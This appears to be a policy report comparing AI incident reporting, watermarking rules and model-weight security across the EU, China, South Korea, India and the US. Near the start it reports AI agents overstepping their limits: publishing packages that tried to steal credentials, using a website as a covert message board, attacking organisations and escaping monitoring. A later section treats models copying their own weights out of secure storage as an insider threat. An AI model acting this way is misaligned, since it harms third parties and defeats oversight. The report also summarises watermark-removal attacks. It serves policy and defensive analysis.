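The uncertainty has already had consequences. According to Herbosch, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The public learned of the episode from independent security researchers, the kind of outsiders the fourth pledge was supposed to encourage. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report on it. OpenAI also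 did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

The Commission toughened its tone over the following months. On 31 July, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had attacked three organisations during testing, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first general requests for information that month. By 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He added that the Commission could recall a model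 in extreme cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission notes that it convened its scientific panel on 9 October for a special meeting about models escaping control.

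The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would let the Commission pursue a case without relying on the definition of a serious incident. The Commission would still have to overcome the exemption for research and testing, and lawyers had questioned in October whether it could.

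## Watermarking: from a tool under development to a required mark

In their fifth promise to the White House, the companies said they would develop a tool for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, and then use it. Most of them had not yet built one. The EU, China, South Korea and India have since made some form of marking or notice compulsory, and China's standard is detailed enough to specify a signal in Morse code.

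### Pledge 5

The White House text calls for "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". It covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, so images from a generator already on the market could stay unmarked permanently. The pledge applies to realistic content, such as a convincing fake photograph of a minister, but not to content that nobody would mistake for reality, such as a cartoon. It also excludes content designed to be recognisable as AI-generated, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

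The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Each company's checking tool only has to recognise that company's output, so a journalist with a suspicious photograph would have to try every tool. Even if none of them found a mark, the picture could still have come from a company that had not made the pledge. However, the signatories pledged to work with standards bodies on a common technical framework.

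The G7 code of October 2023 repeated the rule about identifiers and the promise of a checking tool. It also added a qualification, "technically feasible", that reappears in the EU's and India's rules.

### How marks work and how they fail

A visible label is a word, logo or icon that anyone can read or crop out. OpenAI put a moving logo on videos from its Sora 2 app in autumn 2025, and websites offering to remove it appeared within days.

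Provenance data is stored inside the file. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generating software writes a statement of where the content came from, computes a short code from the statement and the content, and signs that code with a private key. If someone later changes the content or the statement, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot does not copy the record, so the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is too generous in calling such records "tamperproof". A missing record does not prove that a picture is fake, because most genuine photographs never had one. Honest handling can also remove the record. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes content that passes through an editing tool, a compression step and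 an agency before publication, and can lose its data at each hand-off.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny changes to many pixels that a matching detector can recognise, and a good one survives compression and screenshots. An attacker can still remove it by having another AI model redraw the picture. Someone can also copy a watermark onto a real photograph to pass it off as fake. The public can check for watermarks only if the detector is published, but attackers can then use it to keep editing an image until the mark disappears. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often delete the step that adds the mark.

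### A worked example

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set out the standard method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random, then gives a small advantage to the words on one side, called the marked words. The split changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. A detector with the key can recreate the splits and count the marked words.

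Assume each split is half and half. A human writer who knows nothing of the key will land on marked words about half the time. In a passage of n words, of which k are marked, the detector calculates how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

A 200-word passage written by a human would contain 100 marked words on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the detector finds 130, z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24. Only about one human passage in 75,000 would score that high, so this is strong evidence of the watermark. If someone then edits the passage and 110 marked words remain, the score falls to 1.41. About one human passage in eleven would score that high by chance, so the result is not enough to show that the text was watermarked.

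Each word's status depends on the word before it, so changing one word affects both its own status and the next word's. Replacing about 42 per cent of the words at random would leave roughly a third of the original excess, which is the drop from 130 to 110. A paraphrasing tool can replace that many words in seconds.

Length works in the other direction. At 55 per cent marked words, the score is back to 4.24 once the text reaches 1,800 words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found something similar in a follow-up experiment, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), in which the detector needed 800 tokens on average to recognise text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. (A token is a word or part of one.)

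A regulator could instead demand a more sensitive detector, but that would produce more false alarms. A platform that screened a million human-written posts of 200 words would wrongly flag about 13 with a cut-off of 4.24 and about 90,000 with a cut-off of 1.41. A law that demands a "robust" text watermark is therefore vague until someone specifies the length of the text, how much editing the watermark must survive and the acceptable rate of false alarms.

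### The laws side by side

China's rules are the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. South Korea's requirement is in Article 31 of its AI Basic Act, and India's is in its amended rules for online intermediaries. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect last, on 2 August 2026.

| Text | Who must mark or give notice | Media | Form | Penalty |
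|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 5 | Signatories | Audio and visual | Watermark, provenance data or both | None |
| EU | Providers of generative systems; organisations that publish deepfakes or certain text | Audio, images, video, text | Hidden mark by providers, visible label by publishers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Generative services, platforms and users who post | Audio, images, video, text, virtual scenes | Visible and hidden | Depends on other laws |
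| South Korea | Businesses that offer generative AI | Generative AI output, with a stricter rule for realistic fakes | Visible or hidden; realistic fakes need a clear notice | Up to 30 million won |
| India | Services that create or host synthetic content | Realistic audio and visual content | Visible and hidden | Loss of immunity for users' content |

The closest match to pledge 5 is an American law, California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942). It covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden mark that names the provider and system, and offer a free public checking tool that doesn't reveal users' personal data. The law applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. The legislature postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's requirement starts.

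The foreign laws have more mixed origins. China's deep synthesis rules, which predate the pledge, already required hidden labels as well as visible ones. The EU's visible label for deepfakes is older still, but the Commission's original proposal did not require providers to add a machine-readable mark. Negotiators added that duty later, so the pledge or the G7 code could have influenced it. The evidence shows only that this was possible, since neither text contains the four requirements that define the European duty.

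South Korea seems to have borrowed its exception for artistic works from the EU, since the pledge has none. Article 50 of the EU AI Act allows deepfakes in such works to be disclosed in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work", and the Korean Act uses almost the same terms, including both "display" and "enjoyment".

### Text and the exemptions

The rules in the EU, China and South Korea also cover AI-generated text, which the pledge had left out. India's definition, much like the pledge, covers only audio and visual material that looks real and that people would probably take for a real person or event.

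The EU's treatment of text shows the limits of watermarking. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the marking code that supports Article 50, exempts text shorter than 200 tokens because current watermarks are not reliable enough at that length. Longer text must carry a watermark, even though the watermark may be unreliable. To limit the damage from wrong results, a company may restrict its text detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. This is sensible, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms when many texts are checked, but it means that ordinary readers may have no way to check the text that Article 50 is supposed to help them recognise.

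The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrow the duty further. Source code, single words, captions, messages between machines and an AI agent's reasoning steps need no mark. Some professional uses are also exempt, such as engineering designs that never leave the company, and so is "standard editing". In the Commission's examples, standard editing covers grammar correction, colour adjustment and AI translation of a text, but not an AI summary of it. It also covers blurring a face in a photograph, but not removing a person if that changes the photograph's meaning.

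A separate exemption lets a publisher leave the visible label off text about matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The company that made the chatbot still has its own duty to mark the text, so a news article drafted by AI and checked by an editor could lawfully carry a hidden watermark and no visible label.

India exempts routine editing and the good-faith preparation of documents and teaching materials, as long as they do not create a false record. South Korea exempts purely internal use and cases where the use of AI is obvious. In China, a provider may supply a file without the visible label if a user asks for one. The provider must first explain the user's duty to label the file, and must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

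That record departs from the pledge's position on user identity because it lets the provider trace an unlabelled file to a person, even though the mark itself need only identify the provider and the content. The European Commission, by contrast, takes the view that information about who created the content should not be processed for marking and detection.

### What the mark must look like

The pledge left the form of the mark to the companies, whereas China's standard prescribes most of the details. A visible label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent along with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". On an image, the height of the lettering must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the shortest side. A video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start. Audio can carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The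 hidden label is a metadata field called "AIGC" with set entries for the type of content, the producer and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks inside the content but do not require them, so removing the metadata can remove the entire compulsory hidden label.

India's draft rules of October 2025 would also have required a minimum label size, covering at least 10 per cent of a picture or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip's length. The government dropped both figures after objections. The final rules require a prominent label and, "to the extent technically feasible", permanent metadata or another way to trace the content to the service that made it. Services must not let users remove the label or the means of tracing.

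The South Korean ministry's guidelines are the least strict. An on-screen logo or notice is enough while content stays inside the service. Once a user exports it, an invisible watermark is enough if the service has also told the user that AI made the content. Only realistic fakes need a notice that people can clearly recognise.

In the EU, the publisher is responsible for the visible label. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for the label's main element to be the capital letters "AI", and offer an icon that anyone can use for free. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start, unless the publisher uses another recognisable sound and explains it to listeners.

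### What "robust" means in Europe

Article 50(2) requires providers' marking and detection methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as is technically feasible. The pledge used "robust" without explaining it. The European Commission defines robustness as the ability to tell a system's output from other content after "common alterations and adversarial attacks". Reliability is the same ability under normal conditions. In the worked example, the watermark is reliable at 130 marked words but not robust at 110.

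Signatories to the marking code put two marks on most content. They add signed metadata wherever the file format allows it, and an invisible watermark in the content itself as a backup. Plain text in a chat window cannot hold metadata, so the watermark is enough there. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the drafters never name it.

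Bontcheva and colleagues write that marks should survive treatment such as cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing a picture and scanning it. Companies must also test against deliberate removal and forgery. But the code sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify how much paraphrasing a watermark must withstand. Until the field agrees on benchmarks, companies test against their own, and the authorities can review the results.

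A company whose watermark fails after heavy editing can argue that nothing better is feasible. The European Commission limits this defence by judging feasibility by the technology available, regardless of the individual company's resources, though the AI Act allows the cost of a method to be considered separately. For watermarking, the Commission also takes "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, excluding experimental research. In the General-Purpose AI Code, the same phrase means the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot built on it has to meet both standards.

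It is debatable whether the two-mark rule goes further than the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says the code adds no obligations, yet Article 50 does not mention two marks. The drafters reason that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content, so the Act already demands a combination. They accept a single technique if a company can prove it works as well as a combination. IPTC holds that no existing technical solution meets all four requirements. If that is right, companies are relying heavily on the words "technically feasible", whichever method they choose.

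Signing the code gives a company an easier route to compliance but does not guarantee it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms in a recital that such codes do not create a presumption of compliance. As with the General-Purpose AI Code, companies that do not sign must justify their own methods, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them case by case.

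### Checking tools

The checking tool is the part of the pledge that European law has kept most fully. The European Commission considers it a breach to mark content without making a means of detection available. Under the marking code, detection must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the tool is expensive to run. They may never charge regulators, the media or researchers. A company that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities so they can still check old content.

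If detectors remain separate, the journalist still has many tools to try. Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect them. Companies can route queries through a common access method, run a shared detector, add a public "signpost" to the content that identifies which detector software should use, or propose something comparable. A signpost is quick and easy to read, but a signal that everyone can find is presumably also easier to attack. The drafters require that it not weaken the main watermark.

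### Platforms and users

The 2023 pledge covered only AI developers, but China's rules now also apply to platforms, app stores and users. A platform must check each file's metadata for a label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated content. App stores must check whether the apps they list offer AI generation and ask for their labelling materials. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may remove or forge labels or supply tools for doing so.

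India puts extra duties on social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in the country. These platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. The checks have to rely on marks that may be missing or on software that guesses from the content alone. The EU's drafters did not consider such software mature enough to meet Article 50, and made its use optional.

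The AI Act does not require European platforms that only carry other people's content to mark it, though the European Commission "strongly encourages" them to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation. Marks can help them do this, but the duty is looser than China's file-by-file check. The AI Act's visible labelling rule also exempts individuals who post deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons.

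South Korea's Act applies only to businesses that provide AI products or services. A film studio or YouTuber who only uses them has no duty under Article 31. The government announced in December 2025 that it would separately require people who post AI-generated advertisements to label them.

### Penalties and starting dates

Of the four laws, the EU's sets the largest fines for a missing mark. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office handles enforcement, with some exceptions, when the same company or group makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. This should cover most of the big chatbots. National authorities handle most other systems.

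The Omnibus also changed the EU's timetable for older systems. The Commission first proposed a six-month grace period ending on 2 February 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*), but lawmakers cut it to four months. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the original deadline.

| System or content | EU duty applies from |
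|---|---|
| Generative system placed on the market from 2 August 2026 | Its launch |
| Generative system already on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| Visible labels on deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Connected watermark detectors, for signatories of the marking code | 2 February 2027 |

Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the same December date for older systems, so that grace period is now over. Ropes & Gray adds that the extension never covered visible labels, and that nobody has to label content made before 2 August. The EU has therefore replaced the pledge's indefinite exemption for older systems with a four-month one.

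By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the marking code, 103 of them the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Six of the fifteen companies that joined the White House pledge in 2023 had signed the provider section: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine, including Amazon, Adobe and Stability AI, had not, but the duty in Article 50 still applies to any generative system they offer in Europe.

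China's labelling measures set no fines of their own and refer violations to existing laws, which allow regulators to order corrections or suspend a service. Regulators have used their powers mostly against people who post content. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content.

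South Korea can fine a business directly only for failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI. A business that fails to label the output or manages risk poorly can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The Act's grace period postpones most of these fines.

India relies on liability. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, can lose its legal immunity for what users post. This could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine, depending on who sued and for what.

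### Do the marks survive, and does anyone use them?

Image watermarks hold up poorly against deliberate removal. The winning team in a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, removed 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images (Shamshad and colleagues, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, 2025). *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several kinds of image watermark without access to the detectors or knowledge of how each mark worked. It cut the best detection rate to 43 per cent for the most resistant kind, which changes the structure of the picture. The marking code suggests limiting how often people can query a detector as one defence, but this would not stop the attack, which needs no queries.

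These results are about deliberate attacks, but most people who share an AI picture are not trying to hide anything, and two layers should help in those cases. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) examined 60 combinations of provenance data, watermarks and fingerprints (stored descriptions that let a system recognise a known file). It favoured linking signed provenance data to a watermark, which is close to the EU's approach, but warned that attackers could make real content look synthetic. That danger grows as the public comes to trust the marks.

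Companies were slow to adopt watermarks while marking was voluntary. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice and Implications under the new EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and 18 per cent had visible labels for deepfakes. The sample goes well beyond the White House signatories, so the results are better evidence about the market the EU now regulates than about whether those companies kept their pledges.

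Even a well-marked file may reach viewers without a label. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on major social platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video carrying provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a notice in the description. China's rules would require a platform to read that data and show a label, but the AI Act's marking duties would not.

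## Security of model weights: from guarding trade secrets to guarding the public

In the third White House pledge, the companies promised to protect model weights, which they already had strong commercial reasons to protect. The text calls unreleased weights "core intellectual property" and asks each company to guard them against insiders as it guards its other valuable secrets. A company that is careless with all its secrets could be just as careless with its weights and still argue that it had kept the promise.

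Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 114 groups this duty with the duty to identify and reduce systemic risks. Whether protection is adequate therefore depends on the harm a thief could do to other people, regardless of what the weights are worth to their owner.

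The American research organisation RAND (2024) argued for this wider purpose in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, but RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. Because other people would suffer the consequences of any misuse, while the company would bear only the commercial loss, a company that spends just enough to protect its own investment will probably spend too little to protect the public.

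### How the words reached Europe

Part of the EU's text came from the G7 code. The official wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* page suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", and the G7 code has almost the same list. The G7 also recommended "adequate technical and institutional solutions", which became "adequate technical and established solutions" in the recital. Like the missing comma in Recital 110, this odd substitution suggests the EU's drafters worked from the G7 text. The G7 kept the White House's comparison with trade secrets, but the EU dropped it.

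Several of the pledge's ideas survive in the Code in a more exact form.

| Pledge 3 | The Code |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose jobs require it have access | Only the people and software that need access have it, and the company checks this at least every six months |
| A "robust" programme to detect insider threats | Background checks, training, integrity tests for staff, and sandboxes for models |
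| An "appropriately secure environment" | A register of all copies, encryption, and restricted entry to data centres |
| Insider protection to match that of the company's most valuable secrets | Protection to match the attackers the company names |

### What a signatory has to do

In Commitment 6 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues defined "adequate" through a procedure. The signatory first writes a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, criminals and other non-state attackers from outside, and anyone else the company expects to attack. The goal must also account for what the company's models can do now and what they will probably be able to do later.

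The signatory then applies the measures in Appendix 4, most of which pair an objective with a specific method for meeting it. For example, the signatory keeps a secure register of the devices and places that hold the weights so that it can account for every copy. If a listed method does not suit its systems, it can use another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office.

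One measure limits how fast data can leave through any interface with access to the weights. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. If an interface lets out no more than 100 kilobytes per second, a thief needs almost four months to extract one terabyte. The Code does not set a maximum rate, so the company must choose one that fits its Security Goal.

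Appendix 4 also lists competitive bug bounties for public-facing systems, where appropriate. This brings back part of the fourth pledge, but the bounties reward finding security flaws in network software rather than unsafe model answers.

A company may phase in the measures as its model becomes more capable, so a half-trained model can have lighter protection than a finished one. The schedule depends on the model's capability, so a company with a leading model cannot delay the measures just because its security team is not ready.

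Before release, the company must file a report with the AI Office that describes its security goal and defences, how the defences meet the goal, and how far they follow international standards or other guidance. The only guidance the Code names here is RAND's. If someone steals the weights, the company has five days to report it. The duty to protect the weights lasts until the company publishes them for download or securely deletes them. A provider that has not signed the Code has only the legal requirement of "adequate" protection to guide it.

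### Ten professionals and a million euros

The Code defines "non-state external threats" as operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These attackers have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

This is almost word for word the third of RAND's five categories of attacker, with euros in place of dollars. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints all five. Each category has a matching security level (SL), which describes a system that can probably stop that attacker. For SL5, the claim is only that such a system "could plausibly" stop most of the fifth category's operations.

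| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by a top state | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

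RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because a strong defence against either takes a comparable investment. The Code defines insiders separately but borrows RAND's examples, including "a senior member of the organisation's research team". It adds senior management to the front of the list and follows with "other disgruntled employees", which implies that the managers are disgruntled too. The shared wording and the reference to RAND by name leave little doubt that the standard came from RAND, although the subject came from the American pledge.

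Since every Security Goal must cover both groups, the minimum is in effect SL3. The Code sensibly does not require RAND's checklist for that level, because RAND warned that its checklists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### When the insider is the model

The White House pledge treated a model's ability to copy itself only as something to test for. The Code's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A signatory therefore has to test whether its model could do this and also build defences against it.

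Some of the insider measures, such as background checks, make sense only for people. The main measure for models is a sandbox, which failed to contain OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face break-in. Attacking another company is different from stealing one's own weights, but a sandbox is supposed to prevent both, so a company should not rely on it alone. The Code's alerts for unauthorised copying and its limits on outgoing data should work against models as well as people, unless the model has gained control of them.

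### The exemption for weaker models

A signatory does not have to apply these security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. RAND had already reasoned that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The Code extends this reasoning to weaker models, because a criminal who can download a better model for free has little to gain from stealing a worse one.

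Suppose a company's strongest new model exceeds the EU's compute threshold but is still weaker than a rival's open model. Its weights remain valuable property, and the September 2023 version of the pledge covers them, but the Code exempts them because their theft would add little to the danger the public already faces. One strong open release can therefore end the Code's security duty for many closed models at once.

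It is unclear whether a model counts as "inferior" if it is weaker overall but better at, say, biology. Elsewhere the Code compares models one risk at a time, but here it refers only to "capabilities". Its drafters do ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which supports requiring the open model to be at least as good at anything dangerous.

The reasoning behind the exemption also applies better to theft than to tampering. Someone who secretly alters a widely used model can do harm even if a better one is available for free. Yet the exemption also removes Commitment 6's protections against unauthorised access and Appendix 4's checks for sabotaged training data.

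Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. These techniques matter because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance. That requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Recital 115 lists algorithms among the things to secure, but the Code's detailed measures are mostly about weights. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can reveal one in conversation.

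### Weights in other laws

The EU appears to be alone in specifying the minimum kind of attacker that a developer's security must be able to stop. The reporting rule in President Biden's revoked executive order did not require any particular level of security. California's SB 53 keeps the pledge's term "unreleased model weights" and makes large developers publish how they secure those weights against insiders and outsiders, but it lets each developer choose the level of security.

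South Korea's duty to reduce risks throughout a system's life is broad enough to cover theft, but it does not single out weights. The Chinese and Indian AI rules described earlier mostly concern the content that services produce. General cybersecurity and trade secret laws also apply in all these countries, but they do not base the required level of protection on what a stolen model could do.

### Checking defences without exposing them

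Although a journalist can test a watermark, nobody outside a company can safely test how well it guards its model weights. Publishing details of its security would help attackers, which may partly explain why companies averaged only 17 per cent on this pledge when researchers scored their public disclosures.

Under the Code, the AI Office receives the company's full report, and the public summary can leave out anything that would weaken security. However, the company may withhold from the AI Office whatever national security law requires it to keep secret. An American developer that works with its own government against foreign spies might therefore have to withhold details of the defences that matter most against states. The AI Office would also hold descriptions of many leading developers' defences, which would make it worth hacking.

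A written description of a company's defences does not prove that they work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, and warns that companies may complete the required procedures without becoming much safer. The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test the model itself, but it requires independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. It also calls for frequent red-teaming of the company's defences, but only "as appropriate", and the company can use its own staff.

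Gekker and colleagues propose that governments test AI companies' security by attacking their systems more or less continuously, using what intelligence services know about real attackers. They cite American nuclear power stations, each of which has at least two resident government inspectors. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from its recommendations. That calls for caution about the remedies, but the diagnosis is plausible, given how small the AI Office's evaluation unit is. The office would probably need help from member states' agencies to run such tests.

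Confidential computing could let a regulator check one of a company's defences without seeing the others. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the decryption happens inside a sealed part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed proof of which code is running there, and the regulator could verify it without learning anything about the company's network or staff.

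The Code lists this technique, again with the qualifier "as appropriate". Gekker and colleagues point out that chips from different makers have no common standard for attestations, and that most current work covers running models rather than training them. An attestation also cannot show that the approved code is free of flaws or that no other copy of the weights exists.

### Is a criminal gang too weak an opponent?

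Foreign governments have an obvious interest in these models, and they are much more capable than the attackers the Code sets as the minimum to defend against. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged eight of them feasible for states but probably not for criminals or insiders. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Each costs up to $10 million, about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so stealing a model could be much cheaper than training one.

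The gap between criminals and states may also be narrowing. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, warns in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group linked to China had used Claude for espionage with little human input. If three criminals with AI agents can do the work of fifty professionals, they are stronger than the attacker the Code defines, even though they are neither a state nor rich.

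The Code partly deals with this by requiring the Security Goal to include "other expected threat actors". A developer of a leading model would struggle to convince the AI Office that it expects no interest from foreign intelligence services. But the developer is the first to judge which actors to expect, and the Code never mentions states in its security measures.

Feasibility is a better argument for the low minimum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025, the month the Code came out, that no company yet met even SL3, so the Code's minimum already required more than companies were doing. Defending against states is far harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an early attempt to specify the highest level, draws on American government rules for rooms that hold classified information and for enclosures that block radio signals. Gekker and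 colleagues add that no company can handle threats from states on its own.

Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only SL2, rather than the Code's minimum of SL3, for a model that gives meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons. The company reasons that the people who would benefit most from such help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the model. This overlooks the possibility that a more skilled group could steal the weights and publish them. The Code's minimum is safer here, and it applies to Google as a signatory.

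For models that could automate AI research, the same framework recommends SL4 but states that the whole field must adopt it. A company that pays for this security alone falls behind, and a thief can steal from a less careful competitor instead. This is a strong argument for a legal minimum, because a law can bind every competitor in the European market. The Code leaves each company to decide when to start defending against states. It could have set a higher minimum for the most capable models and given companies time to reach it.

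## Safety frameworks and public reports: from publishing to filing with a regulator

A company's safety framework should cover decisions such as when to start defending model weights against states. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them.

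### The promise to stop

The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would also say what it planned to do if a model reached a threshold.

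The companies then went further than anything in the White House text by committing "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

This promise is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it makes the final decision. It can also change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons.

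Some companies had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline. In December 2025, METR, the independent evaluator, listed twelve companies with published policies, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen. That leaves six of the sixteen without one: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

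### From "intolerable" to "acceptable"

In the EU's Code, Samwald and colleagues kept the framework and the promise to stop, but changed the wording of both.

| | Seoul commitments | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop | Mitigations cannot keep risks below the "intolerable" level | The company has not determined that the risks are "acceptable" |
| Who sets the limit | The company, with outside advice | The company, which must justify it in its framework |
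| What stopping covers | Development and deployment | Development, release and use, with withdrawal or recall "as necessary" |
| Changing the framework | Public update with reasons | Dated changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days |

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a signatory's framework to describe its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would call for, and who in the company is responsible for what. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model it covers goes on the market. Measure 1.2 requires the company to carry out the framework, and Measure 1.3 requires a review at least once a year that covers any occasions when the company did not follow it. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give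 the AI Office an unredacted copy.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, gives an example of a tier. In the August version, a model reaches the hacking tier when it has a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security at RAND's level SL3, which is meant to stop a criminal gang. Before releasing it, the company must start checking the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

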